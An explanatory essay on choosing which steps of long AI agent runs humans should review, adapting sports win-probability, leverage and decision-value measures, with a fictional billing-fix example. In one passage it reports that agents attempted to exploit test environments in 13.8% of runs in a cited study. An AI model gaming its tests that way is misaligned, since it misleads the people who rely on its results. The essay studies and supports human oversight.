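# Finding the decisions that matter in long AI agent runs, for human review

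## What is an agent trajectory, and why review only part of it?

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write. Software connects the model to tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser, and returns the results, so the model can work through a task over many rounds without a person typing each instruction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) similarly defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code or messaging other agents. Programmers are the main users so far, and software engineering made up nearly half of Anthropic's sample of about a million tool calls.

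People still have to check what agents do, often by reading the record afterwards, which is impractical when the record is long. One possible remedy is to score each action by how much it changes the agent's chance of success, and have people read only the actions that mattered most. Sports analysts value plays in a similar way, by how much each one changes a team's chance of winning.

### The parts of a run

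An agent works in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software executes it, and the model uses the result, called an observation, to choose its next action. An action and the observation that follows it make up one step. The loop ends when the agent submits its work or reaches its limit on steps or time. *SERA* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, defines a trajectory as the sequence of actions, observations and reasoning from one complete execution. A trajectory is also called a run. The final outcome is the verdict on the finished work. In coding, this usually depends on whether the work passes tests that the agent has not seen.

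In this fictional run, an agent has to fix a shop's billing program that makes some invoices a cent too high. The correct fix is to round only the invoice total, as the tax rules require. The last column gives the agent's chance of success after each step, starting from 0.60.

| Step | Action | Observation | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the project for "round" | Two matches in the billing file | 0.60 |
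| 2 | Read the billing file | The code that adds up an invoice | 0.65 |
| 3 | Run the existing tests | One test fails, by a cent | 0.70 |
| 4 | Edit the file to round every line of the invoice | File saved | 0.10 |
| 5 | Run the tests again | All pass | 0.10 |
| 6 | Look over the change | One line differs | 0.10 |
| 7 | Submit | Hidden tests fail | 0 |

Real coding runs share the same kinds of action. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) sorts the tool calls from 143,209 runs into categories such as search, file reading, editing and testing. The order is also fairly typical. In the real user sessions studied in *SWE-chat* (2026), agents often begin by reading and finish by editing files or saving changes to the project's history.

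Researchers count steps differently. *VERSE* (2026) counts every message as a step, whether it is the task prompt, a model turn or a tool result. By that count, the billing run has about fifteen steps instead of seven.

### How long runs are, and how much a person can read

Seven steps is short, but not absurdly short for a small bug. On 110 programming tasks from spring 2026, Badertdinov and Golubev found that the average number of actions ranged from 12.8 to 54.4. The lowest average was for GPT-5.6 Sol with a generic set of tools, and the highest was for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at the highest of four effort settings. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller open model on real bug reports, and it averaged 61.2 steps. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed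 runs from coding, travel planning, web browsing and other work, and the runs averaged 156.3 steps.

Some runs are far longer. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set agents 20 large jobs, such as rebuilding an existing program in another language, with time limits of two to ten hours. They report a median of 2,347 steps. In one session in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), where a simulated user keeps sending corrections, the agent took more than 1,000 steps. These figures are not directly comparable, as Zhang and colleagues warn. For example, Desai and colleagues list a median of 187 steps for SWE-bench, a standard collection of bug reports, about three times what Shen and colleagues measured on a subset of it.

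Most everyday use involves much shorter runs. In Anthropic's data, the median Claude Code turn, measured from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted around 45 seconds. The length that only about one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to 45 minutes in early January 2026. The difficulty of reading a whole run arises in these rare long turns, which are also where people delegate the most.

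Total token counts overstate how much there is to review. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) The runs that Desai and colleagues logged averaged 27.2 million tokens, but nearly all of that was repetition, because the software resends the accumulated history each time it calls the model. The models' own text was about half a percent of the total, or roughly 145,000 tokens a run. That is still as long as a thick book, and it doesn't include anything the tools returned.

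Checking an agent's run thoroughly can take longer than doing the task. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, cite about two hours for a full annotation of a run on SWE-bench, on tasks that an experienced engineer would finish in about one. They paid experienced data scientists to check runs in which a language model had already flagged suspect steps, and each customer-service run still took about 20 minutes and each data-analysis run about 30. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, concede that studying traces partly defeats the point of delegating. Their eight test users needed 145 seconds on average to answer one question about a run with an existing viewer, and 90 seconds with the viewer Zhao and colleagues had built.

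Reviewing a 60-step run in two hours means spending two minutes on each step. At that pace, a run of 2,347 steps would take 78 hours, or about two working weeks. This estimate is rough because steps differ and readers skim, but the review would still take longer than an afternoon under any plausible correction.

Even researchers who study agent failures use language models to help them review long runs. The failed search-agent runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens. The team judged unguided reading from start to finish prohibitively slow, so a model proposed likely error regions before the annotators began. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covered 1,794 runs with more than 63,000 steps. A model drafted the labels, and two people then went through each complete run to confirm them. A research group can do that once for a dataset, but it isn't feasible for a company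 whose agents produce that many runs in a week. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) argues that if a person must read every line, agents' output can never exceed what people are able to read, and proposes matching the amount of review to the risk of the change.

### What a single action is worth

To choose which steps to read, reviewers need a measure of what each step did. The terms for this measure come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards.

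The state is everything that affects the rest of the run, including the current files, the history so far and the steps left in the budget. The policy is the agent's way of choosing actions. It assigns a probability to every action the agent might take in each state, because language models sample their output and the same agent may act differently in the same state on another try. The agent includes both the model and the software around it, so changing either gives a new policy.

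The value of a state, written V(s), is the result to expect if the policy carries on from there. With a pass-or-fail outcome this is simply the success probability. Shen and colleagues define it that way: at the start it equals the agent's pass rate on the task, and at the end it is 1 or 0. The value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the success probability if the agent takes action *a* now and continues in its usual manner. The advantage is the difference between them:

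A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In the billing run, suppose that after step 3 the agent could make one of two edits. Three times out of four it would round only the total, which leads to success with probability 0.90. One time in four it would round every line, which leads to success with probability 0.10. The value of the state is the average of these success probabilities, weighted by how often the agent would make each edit, which is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70. Rounding every line has an advantage of 0.10 − 0.70 = −0.60, and rounding only the total has an advantage of 0.90 − 0.70 = +0.20.

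Here the advantage appears as a fall from 0.70 to 0.10 in the last column of the table. Shen and colleagues note that this value drop equals the negative of the advantage when the environment is deterministic, meaning the same action always has the same result. When chance plays a part, such as when a website is down or a customer loses patience, the drop reflects both the agent's choice and luck. The drops along a run, counting gains as negative drops, add up to the starting success probability minus the outcome. The billing run started with a success probability of 0.60 and failed, so its drops add up to 0.60.

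All of this measures an action against the agent's own average, not against good practice. If the billing agent had a bad habit of rounding every line 95 times in 100, the value of the state after step 3 would be only 0.14, and the same wrong edit would have an advantage of −0.04. An error that the agent nearly always makes therefore hardly registers at the step where it occurs. Shen and colleagues defend this choice because they want to know where this particular agent lost the task. That seems right for deciding when to restart it, but it leaves a real gap for a person looking for mistakes.

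### Before, during and after

A person can step in at three moments, and a score that suits one of them may be useless at another.

Review before an action runs is the strictest arrangement. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, describe checkpoints where execution pauses until a person gives permission or clarifies something. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, but Anthropic found that new users let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Before the action runs, its result is unknown, so the score can use only the state and the proposed action. It could estimate the action's value, or how much the outcome could change at this point, which sports analysts call leverage. Only prior approval can stop an irreversible action. Such actions seem rare. Anthropic had Claude classify the sampled tool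 calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, with an email to a customer as the typical case.

During a run, a reviewer can see only the steps taken so far. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) puts an automatic predictor in the same position, giving it only the part of the run completed at fixed points between 5,000 and 60,000 tokens. The study excludes runs that have already finished by each point, because there is nothing left to interrupt. At 20,000 tokens, its main decision point, 88% of the active runs had executed a recognisable test command but only 33% contained a recognisable edit, so in many of them a reviewer would have had no repair to judge. At this stage, it is useful to compare the run's current probability of success with what a correction or a fresh start would offer. Claude Code users do intervene during runs, with newcomers interrupting about 5% of turns and experienced users about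 9%.

A reviewer can use hindsight only after the run has ended, when the complete record is available, often with the outcome. Step 4 of the billing run looks harmless at the time, and the tests pass right after it, but the later failure of the hidden tests gives a reader reason to go back. In the failed runs that Zhang and colleagues collected, the error that annotators blamed for the failure came a median of 48 steps before the end. A scoring method used at this stage can compare value drops across the whole run and pick out the largest. Review after the run comes too late to prevent the error, but a person can still reject the work, restart the agent from an earlier point or change its instructions.

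### The proposal and its four assumptions

The proposal is to score each step by its effect on the outcome and have people review the highest-scoring steps. A reviewer of the billing run would read step 4 with a little context around it and skip the rest. Four things must be true for this to work.

Someone must be able to measure the effect, but a finished run shows only one path and one ending. The probabilities in the table are fictional. For a real run, they would have to come from restarting the agent many times partway through the run or from a model's estimate.

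The effect on the outcome must also be concentrated in a few steps. *Drowning in Routine* (2026), a paper on training agents, calls a state routine if every action the agent might take there leads to the same distribution of final results, and critical if not. Decision density is the expected number of critical states divided by the length of the run. The paper treats most turns in real runs as close to routine. In a run of 2,347 steps, a density of 1% would leave about two dozen steps to read, but a density of 30% would leave about 700, which is still too many for a reviewer.

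Review also has to improve the outcome at the steps it reaches. A large value drop marks the step where the agent went wrong, but a reviewer who does not know the tax rule will still approve step 4. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents in their work. One described a single wrong if-statement that invalidated an entire experiment, which they noticed only because they knew the field well enough to distrust the result. The measure that matters for the reviewer is the review effect, the change in the expected outcome from reviewing a step instead of letting it pass. It can be close to zero even at the step with the largest value drop.

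The last assumption is that the outcome captures what people care about. If the billing agent had made the right edit but also emailed every customer, its chance of passing the hidden tests would have been the same. Desai and colleagues found attempts to exploit the test environment in 13.8% of their runs. None of the exploits earned a pass, so the final result alone would not distinguish an agent that tried to cheat from one that just failed. Much research work has no final test. Another person Suh and colleagues interviewed discovered by accident that the agent had set an experiment's sample size to 20 instead of 2,000.

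## How do sports analysts put a value on a single decision?

Baseball analysts have worked on this question for more than sixty years, and the rules of the game made it fairly easy to start. Two teams take turns to bat, and a team's turn lasts until three of its players are out. A team scores a run when one of its players gets all the way round the bases. Each team normally has nine turns, one per inning. Play stops after every pitch, and analysts can describe the situation at each stop with a few numbers. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for Their Investigation* (Baumer, Matthews and Nguyen, 2023) calls such a sport discrete. Soccer and hockey have no such obvious points at which to divide play.

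### From runs to the chance of winning

In *An Investigation of Strategies in Baseball* (1963), George Lindsey built two kinds of table from the records of major-league games. One gives the average number of runs that teams went on to score from each situation before their turn at bat ended. There are 24 situations, because runners can occupy the three bases in eight ways and there can be zero, one or two outs. Baumer and colleagues reproduce the figures for 1959 and 1960. With nobody out, teams went on to score an average of 0.461 runs when the bases were empty and 2.220 when all three were full.

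Such a table can be used to value a tactic. In a sacrifice bunt, the batter taps the ball softly and accepts an out so that a runner on first base can move to second. With nobody out beforehand, the bunt lowers expected runs from 0.813 to 0.671, or by about a seventh of a run. But Lindsey also counted how often teams scored nothing at all, which was 60.4% of the time from the position before the bunt and 61.0% from the position after it. So a team that needs several runs should not bunt, but bunting barely changes the chance of scoring at least one run.

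The price depends on the goal, and the real goal is to win. Lindsey's other table therefore gave the probability of winning for each score and inning. The most valuable runs turned out to be the one that ties the game and the one that puts the batting team ahead. Analysts now use the same quantity with a fuller description of the game, and they call it win probability:

W(s) = the probability that the team wins, given game state s

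One way to calculate a team's win probability is to work backwards from the end of the game, a method Palmer (2016) used in the 1970s and describes in *Player Win Averages (1946-2015)*. Suppose the home team is one run behind in its last turn at bat, with two outs and a runner on third base. If it scores two or more runs, it wins. If it scores exactly one, the game goes to extra innings, and an average team wins half of those. In Lindsey's data, teams in this situation scored exactly one run with frequency 0.208 and more than one with frequency 0.054. The win probability is therefore 0.208 ÷ 2 + 0.054, or about 0.16. Palmer then used the values for the last half-inning as the values of the possible endings of the half-inning before it, and so on back to the first pitch.

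### Win probability added

Mills and Mills (1970), in *Player Win Averages*, turned win probabilities into a score for every play. The two brothers had records of some 155,000 plays from a full season, which showed how often each situation led to each other one. A computer then played out thousands of imaginary games from each of nearly 8,000 situations. The score of a play is the team's chance of winning after it minus the chance before it. The usual name today is win probability added:

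WPA = W(after the play) − W(before the play)

Their best-known case is the home run with which Bobby Thomson won the 1951 National League title for the New York Giants. The Giants were two runs behind in their last turn at bat, with one out and two runners on base. In computer simulations, the home team won 264 games in 1,000 from that position, so the home run raised the Giants' chance of winning from 0.264 to 1, a gain of 0.736. In batting statistics, it counts the same as a home run that Frank Howard hit in 1969 with his team six runs behind in the ninth inning, which barely changed his team's chance of winning.

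Each play starts from the win probability at which the last one ended. When an analyst adds up all the changes in a game, every probability in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Only the two ends remain:

sum of WPA = result − W(start), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss

Two equal teams each start with a win probability of 0.5, so the winner's plays add up to +0.5 and the loser's to −0.5, however much the probability swings during the game. Over any stretch of play, the values likewise add up to the change in win probability. In The Hardball Times' *Crucial Situations*, the baseball analyst Tom Tango valued the plays in a famous collapse by the Chicago Cubs in October 2003. The Cubs led the Florida Marlins 3–0 in the eighth inning, with the Marlins batting, and had a win probability of 0.936.

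| Marlins' play | Leverage index before the play | Cubs' win probability after it | WPA for the Cubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mordecai flies out | 0.95 | 0.956 | +0.020 |
| Pierre doubles | 0.59 | 0.924 | −0.032 |
| Castillo walks | 1.23 | 0.873 | −0.051 |
| Rodriguez singles, one run scores | 2.28 | 0.792 | −0.081 |
| Cabrera reaches base on a fielding error | 3.52 | 0.684 | −0.108 |
| Lee doubles, two runs score | 5.18 | 0.321 | −0.363 |
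| Cubs walk Lowell on purpose | 3.01 | 0.314 | −0.007 |
| Conine flies out, one run scores | 4.60 | 0.237 | −0.077 |
| Cubs walk Hollandsworth on purpose | 2.12 | 0.227 | −0.010 |
| Mordecai doubles, three runs score | 2.92 | 0.033 | −0.194 |
| Pierre singles, one run scores | 0.23 | 0.017 | −0.016 |
| Castillo pops out | 0.08 | 0.018 | +0.001 |

The last column adds up to −0.918, which is 0.018 minus 0.936. Two of the twelve plays, the doubles by Lee and Mordecai, account for about 60% of the fall.

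A play's total change in win probability doesn't show how much each player contributed to it. When Cabrera hit the ball to the shortstop, a clean catch and throw would have raised the Cubs' chances of winning from 0.792 to 0.868. The shortstop fumbled, and their chances fell to 0.684. Tango therefore gave +0.076 to the ball the pitcher induced and −0.184 to the fumble, which add up to the recorded change of −0.108. To separate the two, Tango had to estimate what the win probability would have been if the shortstop had made the play.

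### Leverage

Win probability added can be calculated only after the play, but a manager deciding whether to bring in the best pitcher needs to know beforehand how much the play could change the team's chance of winning.

Tennis offers the simplest case, because a point has only two possible outcomes. In 1977 Carl Morris defined the importance of a point as the chance of winning the game after winning the point, minus the chance after losing it. *Klaassen & Magnus's 22 Myths of Tennis* (2016) gives the formula for a server who has won *a* points in the game against the receiver's *b*:

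Importance(a, b) = P(a + 1, b) − P(a, b + 1)

A tennis server who wins 60% of points has a 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69, probability of winning the game from deuce, where a player must go two points ahead. At 30–40, losing the point loses the game and winning it brings deuce, so the point has an importance of 0.69. At 40–0, winning the point wins the game, and losing it makes the score 40–15, where the server still has a 95% chance of winning the game, so the importance is only 0.05.

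*Monte Carlo Tennis* (Newton and Aslam, 2006) applies the idea to games and sets as well as points. A point affects the match only through its game, so if points are independent, its importance to the match is its importance to the game multiplied by the game's importance to the match. For example, a point with an importance of 0.69 to a game whose importance to the match is 0.10 has an importance to the match of 0.069. Importance also depends on who is playing. For a server who wins 80% of points, the importance of the point at 30–40 rises to 0.94.

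A baseball play can end in many more ways. Tango's leverage takes the size of the change in win probability for each possible event, ignoring its sign, and weights it by how likely the event is:

Leverage(s) = Σ p(e) × |W(s after e) − W(s)|

Leverage index(s) = Leverage(s) ÷ average leverage

The average runs over all game situations, weighted by how often they occur, so an ordinary moment has an index of 1.

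In Tango's example, the home team leads by three runs in the ninth inning, and the visitors are batting with runners on first and second and nobody out. The home team's win probability is 0.841. In a simplified game with only two events, the batter is out 67% of the time, which raises that probability by 0.069, or hits a single 33% of the time, which lowers it by 0.140. The leverage is the average size of these changes, 0.67 × 0.069 + 0.33 × 0.140 = 0.092. Dividing this by the average leverage over recent seasons, 0.0346, gives an index of 2.7. When Tango included every kind of event, the index was 2.9.

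Without the absolute values, the gain and the loss in this example would cancel. In a consistent model, the expected change is always zero because the win probability before a play is the average of the probabilities after it. Leverage measures how widely the outcomes spread around that average.

For a tennis point that the server wins with probability *p*, the same definition gives a leverage of 2p(1 − p) times Morris's importance. When the result is nearly certain, leverage is therefore close to zero even if importance is high, as with a vital shot that a player makes 99 times in 100. Tango makes the same point about pitchers in the third part of *Crucial Situations*. The standard index assumes average players, but if everyone knew that a pitcher would get three straight outs, the leverage would be zero. An agent's habitual errors are also nearly certain, so leverage tends to miss them,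 just as the advantage does.

Other analysts have tried to measure the same thing by looking at one particular result. Doug Drinen asked how much a perfect pitcher would gain by ending the inning without allowing a run, and Keith Woolner asked how much difference exactly one run would make. *Crucial Situations, Part 2* compares their measures with Tango's for a tied ninth inning with the visitors batting, the bases full and nobody out. On a scale where 1 is average, Drinen's measure gives 8.4, Woolner's 1.04 and Tango's 2.9. Tango objects that the other two ignore how likely their chosen result is. An average pitcher allows at least one run from that situation 87.5% of the time, so the scoreless inning in Drinen's measure is unlikely.

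Tango's figure seems the most sensible of the three for describing the moment. But Drinen's question is closer to what a reviewer of an agent's run would ask, because the reviewer hopes to make a good result more likely than it normally is. The danger is assuming that the reviewer is perfect, as Drinen assumed the pitcher was.

High leverage is fairly rare. According to FanGraphs' *Get to Know*, a guide to the index, about 10% of real game situations score above 2 and about 60% score below 1. Palmer, who independently developed the same measure and called it stress, warns that a few appearances can outweigh hundreds of others. Mike Trout's ten highest-leverage turns at bat in 2015 had about as much leverage as his 200 lowest combined.

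High leverage also doesn't guarantee a large change in win probability. In the Cubs' inning, Conine came to bat with an index of 4.60 and moved the win probability by 0.077, while Mordecai's second turn had an index of 2.92 and moved it by 0.194. A reviewer who had to choose before knowing the results would rightly have prioritized Conine's turn.

### The choice and the result

A coach controls the choice but has much less control over what follows, and the fourth-down decision in American football separates the two clearly. A team gets four attempts, or downs, to advance the ball ten yards. If it fails, the other team takes over where the ball lies, so most teams kick on fourth down. They either punt the ball far down the field, so that the opponent starts further from scoring, or try a field goal for three points. The alternative is to "go for it", which means using the last attempt to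 gain the remaining yards.

Suppose a football team faces a fourth down with a win probability of 0.46. Going for it succeeds half the time. Success would raise the win probability to 0.60 and failure would lower it to 0.36, so going for it is worth 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.48. Punting is worth 0.44. The coach goes for it and the attempt fails.

The choice was right, by 0.04 over punting. The play nevertheless records a WPA of 0.36 − 0.46 = −0.10. The starting figure of 0.46 reflects what teams usually do in this position, and here it would fit a league in which half of them punt. Measured against that habit, the −0.10 splits into two parts:

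- the choice: 0.48 − 0.46 = +0.02
- the result: 0.36 − 0.48 = −0.12

The first part is the advantage, as defined earlier for agents, and the second is luck. If the coach had punted, the choice would have scored −0.02, and an average punt would also have produced a WPA of −0.02. The punt would have been the mistake, but someone who reviewed only the plays with the largest drops would examine the failed attempt and skip the punt.

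When the Cubs intentionally walked Lowell and Hollandsworth, only one result was possible, so the changes of −0.007 and −0.010 belong entirely to the manager's decisions. Luck affects the results of most other decisions. To judge those, an analyst needs the value of the option the coach turned down, which the record of a single game does not contain.

Football analysts estimate the value of a decision by pooling data from many games. In 1971 Virgil Carter and Robert Machol estimated how many points a first down was worth in each ten-yard strip of the field. Baumer and colleagues reproduce their table, in which the value rises from −1.245 points at 95 yards from the opponent's goal line to +6.041 at 5 yards. The negative value means the opponent was more likely to score next.

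*Do Firms Maximize?* (Romer, 2005) extended this approach to test whether coaches choose well on fourth down. Romer used the first quarters of 732 professional games and defined 101 situations, one for a first down at each yard line and two for kickoffs. The value of a situation is the net points a team scores before the next situation arises, plus the value of that next situation, with the sign reversed if the opponent has the ball. Since each value depends on the others, Romer estimated them all together. Romer also counted the kickoff after the next score, where Carter and Machol had stopped at the score itself.

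Romer used these values to estimate the value of kicking and of going for it on fourth down. For kicks, Romer averaged the values of the outcomes of real kicks. Teams went for it too rarely to use the same method, so Romer took the results of 4,733 third-down plays and calculated what they would have been worth on fourth down. The results of actual fourth-down attempts, taken from whole games, almost exactly matched what the third-down data predicted.

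Coaches were far too cautious by this standard. On the 1,068 fourth downs where going for it was better on average, they kicked 959 times. On the 1,604 where kicking was better, they went for it only 9 times.

The clearest case is a fourth down two yards from the opponent's goal line. A field goal is almost certain and brings three points. A touchdown is worth about seven points and the attempt succeeds about three times in seven, so both choices bring about three immediate points on average. But a failed attempt leaves the opponent with the ball near its own goal line, which is a large advantage for the team that tried. Romer estimated that going for it is worth 3.7 points and kicking 2.4, a difference of about 3 percentage points in the chance of winning. Teams kicked all nine times they were in this position.

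Romer accepts that some decisions should change when coaches know things the averages leave out, such as the weather or an injury. But he finds it implausible that this explains the whole pattern, because coaches would have to know, on the large majority of fourth downs, that their chances were well below average. Later work by Yam and Lopez, summarised by Baumer and colleagues, used win probability directly and also found the coaches too conservative. It estimated that a better strategy would add about 0.4 wins a season, compared with Romer's rough figure of slightly more than one win every three seasons.

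### Nearer goals for games that flow

Romer valued plays in points even though the aim was to maximise wins. This works only while the chance of winning rises roughly in proportion to points. Romer estimated that, in the first quarter, seven extra points raise the chance of winning by 16.2 percentage points and three raise it by 6.8. The ratio of those gains is 2.40, close to the 2.33 ratio of the points themselves. Near the end of the game, the gains are no longer proportional. A team that is two points behind with seconds left should much prefer a certain three points to a three-in-seven chance of seven, even though both average three points.

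Soccer analysts have little choice but to value an action by its effect on the chance of scoring soon, rather than on the chance of winning. A match contains well over a thousand passes, tackles and dribbles but usually only two or three goals. An ordinary midfield pass changes the chance of winning by less than any model's margin of error. It changes the chance of scoring in the next half-minute much more, and a model can learn to estimate that chance from many more examples.

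Expected possession value, which analysts first developed for basketball, is the number of points a team can expect from its current possession, given the positions of the ball and all the players. Soccer versions usually estimate the chance that the team scores the next goal minus the chance that the opponent does. Analysts can recalculate the value many times a second, so they can value a pass by subtracting the value just before it from the value just after it. This requires tracking data, which record every player's position throughout the match.

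VAEP (Valuing Actions by Estimating Probabilities) needs only a list of the actions on the ball. It uses two models trained on past matches. One estimates the chance that the team scores within the next ten actions, and the other the chance that it concedes. An action's value is

VAEP = change in the chance of scoring − change in the chance of conceding

Suppose a defender plays a long pass forward. The team's chance of scoring soon rises from 0.010 to 0.030, and its chance of conceding rises from 0.010 to 0.015 because its defence is now stretched. The value of the pass is the first rise minus the second, 0.020 − 0.005 = +0.015.

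That figure would be the same even if the defender's team were one goal ahead in the last minute, when a second goal would add almost nothing and conceding would lose them the win. The pass would then be a mistake despite its positive score. Unlike win probability added, the values also don't add up to the result of the match. For most of a match, these drawbacks seem acceptable in exchange for a score that registers ordinary actions at all. A long agent run may need a similar compromise, since most of its steps barely change the chance of final success.

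### Costly errors in rare situations

How much damage an error does is separate from how often a player has the chance to make it. *Baseball, An Extensive-Form Game-Theoretic Duel* (Ferrando and Kohn, 2026) combines the two for a single batter's turn. In its model, the pitcher chooses a type of pitch and a location, and the batter chooses whether to swing without knowing what is coming. Each pitch either ends the turn or adds a ball or a strike to the count. Four balls let the batter walk to first base and three strikes make an out, so there are twelve possible counts before the turn ends.

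Ferrando and Kohn used major-league data from April 2024 to estimate the result of each pair of choices. They then worked backwards from a full count (three balls and two strikes) to find the best mixture of choices for both players at every count. From this they could calculate how many runs a pitcher would give away by throwing any particular pitch and playing well afterwards. They call the largest such loss at a count its conditional leverage. This differs from Tango's leverage, which measures the average swing.

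To see how much a count matters from the start of the turn, they multiply this loss by the probability of getting there:

reach-weighted leverage = probability of reaching the count × largest loss from a wrong choice there

In their preliminary figures for the pitcher, the highest value comes at three balls and one strike, with a runner on third base and nobody out. The worst pitch there gives up about 0.556 extra runs, which is a lot for one pitch. But well-played turns reach that count only about 4.14% of the time, so the reach-weighted figure is 0.0230 runs. Every turn starts at no balls and no strikes, so a wrong choice there that gave up just 0.024 extra runs would add up to more runs over a season, if the pitcher made each error whenever the chance arose.

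The same arithmetic applies to Romer's fourth downs. Kicking from two yards out lowers a team's chance of winning by about 3 percentage points, but it came up only nine times in 732 first quarters. Two teams play each quarter, so that is about once in every 163 first quarters a team plays. Averaged over all the first quarters a team plays, the loss is about 0.02 percentage points. All the mistaken first-quarter kicks together lowered a typical team's chance of winning by about 0.5 percentage points a game, mostly through smaller errors that coaches made more often.

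Which figure to use depends on when the review takes place. Once a game or an agent's run has reached a rare state, the probability of reaching it no longer matters, so the reviewer should consider the full harm an error there would do. An engineer deciding which of an agent's habits to correct before its next thousand runs should weight the harm from each error by how often the situation that leads to it will come up.

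## How far can win-probability figures be trusted in sport?

Win probability added, leverage and the value of a fourth-down choice all come from subtracting one win probability from another. Analysts can't observe a win probability, only who won, so they estimate it from other games that passed through similar situations. Any error in the estimates carries over into these measures.

### One result for a whole game

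Football analysts have data on many plays but far fewer results. They commonly train a machine-learning model on first-down plays to predict the winner from the score, the time left, the position of the ball and so on. The public records of professional games from 2006 to 2021 contain 229,635 such plays, but these come from only 4,101 games. Each game has about 56 of them, all with the same result. If a team wins on a lucky bounce in the last minute, every play it made earlier in the game enters the data as a play by a winning team.

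The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give an equally accurate estimate. Here it must lie between the number of games and the number of plays. We can't work it out from real games, because measuring an estimate's accuracy requires knowing the true win probability. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025), in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, therefore invented a game simple enough for them to calculate that probability exactly.

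In Brill and colleagues' "random walk football", the ball starts in the middle of a field four steps long, and each play moves it one step left or right with equal probability. A team scores a point when the ball reaches the opponent's end, and the ball then returns to the middle. The team ahead after 56 plays wins, and a coin flip settles ties. Brill and colleagues calculated the true win probability of every situation by working backwards from the end of the game, much as Palmer did for baseball. They then generated 100 artificial datasets of 4,101 games each, trained a standard model on each, and compared its estimates with the true probabilities.

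The models were only as accurate as they would have been with 56% as many plays, each from a separate game. With half as many games, the figure was 31% of the smaller number of plays, so the effective amount of data fell by nearly three-quarters. This is a problem for analysts who want to use only recent seasons because the sport has changed. Discarding the extra plays doesn't help, since models trained on one play per game did much worse. Brill and colleagues expect the loss to be greater in real football, which has far more possible situations.

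They also tested whether analysts can tell how wrong their estimates are. The usual method is bootstrapping. The analyst resamples the plays at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then refits the model and repeats the process (101 times here). The middle 90% of the estimates form an interval that should contain the true win probability 90% of the time.

| What the analyst redraws | Intervals that contain the truth | Average width, in percentage points |
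|---|---|---|
| Single plays | 60% | 2.7 |
| Whole games | 71% | 3.6 |
| Whole games, then plays within each | 76% | 4.2 |
| The same, but with only 35% as many games | 90% | 6.3 |

A realistic interval around an estimate of 0.50 would therefore run from about 0.47 to 0.53. Even the widest intervals contained the true win probability only about 85% of the time when it was near 0.3 or 0.7, where the game is still undecided and decisions matter. Brill and colleagues found the 35% setting by checking against the true probabilities, which are unknown for real games. They suggest tuning it on a very realistic football simulator instead, but one person they know needed eight months to build one.

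### Which fourth-down recommendations hold up

The clearest mistake by teams in Romer's study, kicking from two yards out, lowered their chance of winning by about 3 percentage points, which is less than half the width of those intervals. The effect could still be real, because two estimates from the same model share some of their errors, and shared errors cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. An analyst comparing two options therefore needs the uncertainty of the difference between their estimates.

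*Analytics, have some humility* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2025) estimates how much recommendations for real fourth downs depend on the particular games in the data. The researchers created 101 datasets by resampling games at random, then resampling each team's possessions within those games. They fitted a full decision model to each dataset, and each model recommended going for it, punting or kicking a field goal. The more models agree with the original recommendation, the less it depends on the particular games.

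In a 2023 game, the New England Patriots were four points behind on fourth down, with three yards to gain and 17 yards from the goal line. A popular public model by the analyst Ben Baldwin rated going for it a strong choice, with a chance of winning 3.6 percentage points higher than for a field goal attempt. Brill and colleagues' model estimated the gain at 1.1 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to +5, and the field goal came out ahead in 44% of the refitted models.

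The size of an estimated gain is only a rough guide to its reliability. In a game between the Chicago Bears and the New York Jets, a field goal appeared to be worth 4.2 percentage points of win probability more than going for it, but it was not the better choice in 40% of the models. For the Baltimore Ravens, punting appeared to be worth only 1.3 percentage points more, but the interval ran from 0 to 3, and Brill and colleagues were confident in the recommendation.

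They applied the method to every fourth down from 2018 to 2022. They called a recommendation confident if at least 83% of the models produced it and uncertain if fewer than 67% did. They found that 48% of the recommendations were confident and 27% were uncertain. The estimated gain was under one percentage point on 44% of the plays, and most of those recommendations were uncertain. Nearly all recommendations with an estimated gain above four percentage points were confident, but only 13% of plays had a gain that large.

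These figures probably understate the uncertainty, because bootstrapping does not detect errors that every refitted model shares. For example, the public data record the distance to gain in whole yards, so a team that needs a few inches looks the same as one that needs a full yard. Baldwin's model and theirs also differed by 2.5 points on the Patriots' decision, and redrawing the data for either model alone would not necessarily reveal that difference.

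Romer's broad conclusion that coaches are too cautious still holds. On the plays where Brill and colleagues were confident about the right choice, coaches chose correctly 91% of the time when they should have kicked, but only 49% when they should have gone for it. The evidence for this general pattern is much stronger than the evidence about most single decisions.

### Calibration

A common test of a probability model is whether it is calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as it predicts. For example, teams should win 70% of the time from the situations it rates at 70%. Yeh, Rice and Dubin (2020), in *Evaluating real-time probabilistic forecasts with application to National Basketball Association outcome prediction*, point out that a useful forecast also needs skill, which is the ability to distinguish one case from another. It rains on about 33% of days in New York, so a forecast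 of 33% every day would be calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

Yeh and colleagues tested the live win probabilities that the sports network ESPN publishes for professional basketball. The figures were well calibrated but did not forecast significantly better than a simple formula based on the score difference and the teams' relative strength. A formula like that can forecast well and still be useless for valuing decisions, because stealing the ball doesn't change its estimate until somebody scores.

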